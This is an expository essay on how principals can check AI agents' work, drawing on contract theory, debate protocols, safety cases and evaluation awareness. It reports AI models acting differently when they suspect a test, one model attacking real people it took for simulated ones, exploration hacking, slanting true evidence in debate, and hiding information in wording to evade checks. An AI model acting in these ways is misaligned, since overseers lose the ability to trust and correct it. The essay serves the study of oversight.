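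Developers usually check such code with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are easy to repeat, but they can miss any fault that the chosen inputs don't trigger. For example, tests on normal Lean files would have missed the Lean kernel bug, because another part of Lean examined each definition first and caught the bad expression before it reached the kernel. Only code that bypassed that part could expose the bug.

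Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, runs tests on AI systems' fixes for real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If good work can fail a check, a principal who pays only for work that passes would have to pay more.

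FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades each change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code. A maintainer may refuse a working change, for instance because it will be hard to maintain. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. By this standard, someone still has to check which changes are acceptable, even when a leading model wrote them.

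A person can check AI-written code line by line for one change at a time, but not for a whole program. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Even working ten hours a day, the engineer would have had less than a second per line, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

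A translated program is easier to check than a new one because the original can serve as a rough specification. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs without defining correct behaviour themselves. This won't reveal faults that the two versions share, or differences on inputs that nobody tried.

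## What the theorems assume about the agent and the task

The proofs for the contracts and protocols described so far assume things about the agent and its task that may not be true when the agent is an AI model.

### Contracts and training rewards

In contract theory, the agent knows the contract before it acts and picks whatever earns it most after costs. A training reward, by contrast, only makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the model needn't know what the reward is or want it. Training might produce a model that pursues reward, or one that just keeps the habits that training rewarded.

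This removes some of the principal's difficulties. A reward is only a number, so she loses nothing by giving it. It can also be negative, so she avoids the problem of limited liability, which made her overpay in the earlier examples. A model has no reason to avoid effort unless its training penalises long answers or heavy computation.

Small differences in payment matter less to a training algorithm than to a rational agent, because the algorithm has to detect them in noisy samples. In the counting scheme with three variables, an agent that answers 5 when the true count is 4 loses 0.03 on average, while each payment for the false answer is 0.25 above or below its mean. It takes about 256 trials for the average loss to be twice the typical sampling error. With 20 variables, if half of the assignments satisfy the formula and the answer is off by one, it takes more than four trillion trials.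 A principal could make up for a small reward gap in a contract by multiplying the payments, but in training this multiplies the noise by the same factor.

Very rare audits don't work in training either. A one-in-a-million check can deter a rational agent because the agent can reason about a bonus it has never received. But a training algorithm learns only from rewards that the model gets, and in 100,000 training runs there is a 90% chance that no such check happens. The principal could describe the bonus in the model's instructions, but that would help only if the model already cared about it.

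A contract pays the agent for as long as it works, whereas a reward has no further effect once training stops. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a trained system can go wrong. The reward may not match what the developer wants, or the system may learn the right behaviour in training and then pursue something else in new situations. Better scoring rules and protocols address only the first problem.

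### Whether training finds the equilibrium

The debate theorems show that honest strategies do best in equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case to work out what else a developer would have to show before relying on this result. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why people can safely use a system for a given purpose.

Their example is an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

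1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment stops the error rate from rising much.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for the first claim. Fast algorithms exist for similar games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments so that people don't learn about them. An agent in contract theory would never give up payment this way, because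 payment is all it wants.

One possible test is to freeze one debater and train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impossibly long process in which human judges, or a simulation of them, assess every argument and counterargument. Debate has to give nearly the same results as this process, and the results have to be true. Even the full process could fail, because some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, comes from experience with many cases and may be hard to defend step by step. In prover-estimator debate, a debater could also change the sense of a term between subclaims without the judge noticing. Random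 human errors should average out over training, but shared biases won't, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure.

The third claim depends on debating every action and regularly retraining the model on the results. This helps only if the system can't do much damage between updates. If a single decision could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late.

To illustrate the fourth claim, suppose each run has 1,000 steps, 0.1% of steps are wrong, and sabotage takes at least ten wrong steps in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes ten errors in one run out of ten, and none in the others, has the same error rate and sabotages 10% of its runs. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a check in which a copy of the model, trained as a checker, debates the finished paper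 repeatedly. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In industries such as defence, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that AI researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify deployment.

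### Predictable checks

Random audits work only if the agent can't predict them. In the earlier example with $100 of work, the principal checked 1% of answers and paid a bonus of $20,000 for each correct answer she found. Suppose the agent learns to recognise 90% of the jobs she will check, and mistakes 5% of ordinary jobs for checks. When it thinks a job is ordinary, the chance of a check is only about 0.1%, so the bonus would have to rise to about $188,000 to make honest work worthwhile.

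AI models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

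The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it may be just as suspicious during ordinary jobs. Models also mistake real situations for tests. During one of the institute's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

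The evidence on how suspicion changes behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, such as meeting a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.
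- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work, and the author calls it very tentative.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

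The principal can make checks harder for the agent to recognise by deciding what to check after the agent has finished. In protocols where the prover first commits to all its answers, there is no check for the prover to recognise while it works. This doesn't help with tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, and an agent may still know which kinds of work the principal can never check.

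### Tasks that nobody can write down

Even when a task depends on human judgement, the single-prover protocols assume that the principal has a program specifying which questions to ask the expert and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which the principal lacks even a description of the computation. Someone who trains an AI system to do a task that no person knows how to do is in this position. Debate helps only partly, because people must still be able, in principle, to check each step of an agent's argument for its plan.

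Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. The parties may be unable to foresee everything, may find it too expensive to write down, or may know that no court could verify whether a condition was met. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, a reward for carrying boxes across a room may include no penalty for breaking a vase that stands in the way. A robot that optimized only this reward would knock the vase over if that was faster, whereas a human worker paid only for boxes would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense supply the terms the contract leaves out.

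Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps in their instructions, as people do. Today's language models encode a lot of information about human customs, so they can often guess what an instruction leaves out. But each guess is another judgement the principal may have to check.

### Work that the measure leaves out

A principal may know exactly what she wants but be able to measure only part of it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with a model in which an agent divides its effort among several tasks.

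Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between making code pass its tests and making it easy to maintain. The principal can count the tests passed but can't measure maintainability. The code's value to her is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The programmer is willing to work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided. If the principal pays only the wage and asks for an even split, she gets code worth 25, but if she adds even a small bonus for each test passed, the programmer spends all ten hours on tests and the code is worth nothing to her.

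Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives for competing tasks should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This helps explain why paying teachers by their pupils' test scores is controversial, since teachers might neglect whatever the tests don't measure.

In AI training, the closest equivalent to a weak incentive is optimising the reward less. That would have helped the mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, but only if the principal had known when to stop. A fixed wage works only because the programmer is willing to do good work without a bonus. A model will do the same only if something else in its training has taught it to.

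If the principal can also measure maintainability, she can pay according to whichever task received fewer hours. The programmer would then earn most by dividing the time evenly.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Debate is meant to lead the judge to the right answer, but many arguments can support the same answer. In the company records example, several pages might each prove that the company broke the law. An agent that wanted to get a particular manager into trouble could choose the page with that manager's name on it. The verdict would be correct and the page genuine, but the judge might be misled about who was responsible.

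Holland, Zhu and Xue study this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win by selecting true evidence that points towards poor maintenance. They show that in doubly efficient debate, where an agent states a probability at each step, the agent can shift each probability by too little to affect the outcome. Over many steps, these shifts can still convey a lot about a question the judge never asked.

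A proposed partial remedy lets the opponent object to a slant that persists over many steps, even if no single step is far enough off to challenge. The judge then has to check a series of steps instead of one. The remedy limits the strategy studied, but not every way of choosing among true statements.

Agents have similar freedom when a task has many acceptable answers. The AI Security Institute's research agenda gives the example of research advice, where an AI system could choose, from several proposals that look equally good, the one that leaves an opening for a later attack. It could also hide information in the wording for its own later use. One suggestion to narrow the agent's choice is to accept only answers whose text has a particular hash value, but the agent can get around this by rewording its preferred answer until it matches. If one text in a thousand qualifies, that takes about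 a thousand tries. The institute is looking for methods that would force the agent to choose at random among equally good answers.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

These methods are useful only if checking an agent's work, with whatever help the agent or its opponent can give, takes less effort than doing it. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, thinks checking is much easier than doing the work in nearly every field. His main example is research, where people can recognise a good contribution far more easily than they can make one.

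John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window while warm air from outside leaks into the building to replace it. A second hose, which supplies the machine with outdoor air, largely avoids this. Buyers feel cold air coming from the single-hose machine and give it good reviews, so the inferior design keeps selling. Wentworth tested one in 2022 and found that it cooled better with a second hose. Christiano argued that the loss from having one hose was smaller than Wentworth supposed.

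Checking work can be easier or harder than doing it. Factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the factors to check them is easy. On the other hand, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will. Similarly, writing a short program without a hidden back door is easier than showing that someone else's program doesn't have one.

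The air conditioner is hard to judge until somebody points out the leak. A US government rating for portable models now accounts for the warm air that leaks in, so a buyer who knows about the problem can compare the numbers. Debate also relies on flaws becoming obvious once someone names them. This supports Christiano's position for flaws of that kind, but not for obfuscated arguments, where neither agent can find the flaw.

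Christiano's example also mostly involves authors who aren't trying to fool their readers. Training a model against a judge rewards whatever errors the judge misses, so the judge's success with ordinary research may not carry over to the model's work. An honest programmer knows their code has no back door because they didn't put one there, but a principal who receives code from an untrusted agent has to rule out every place where one could be.
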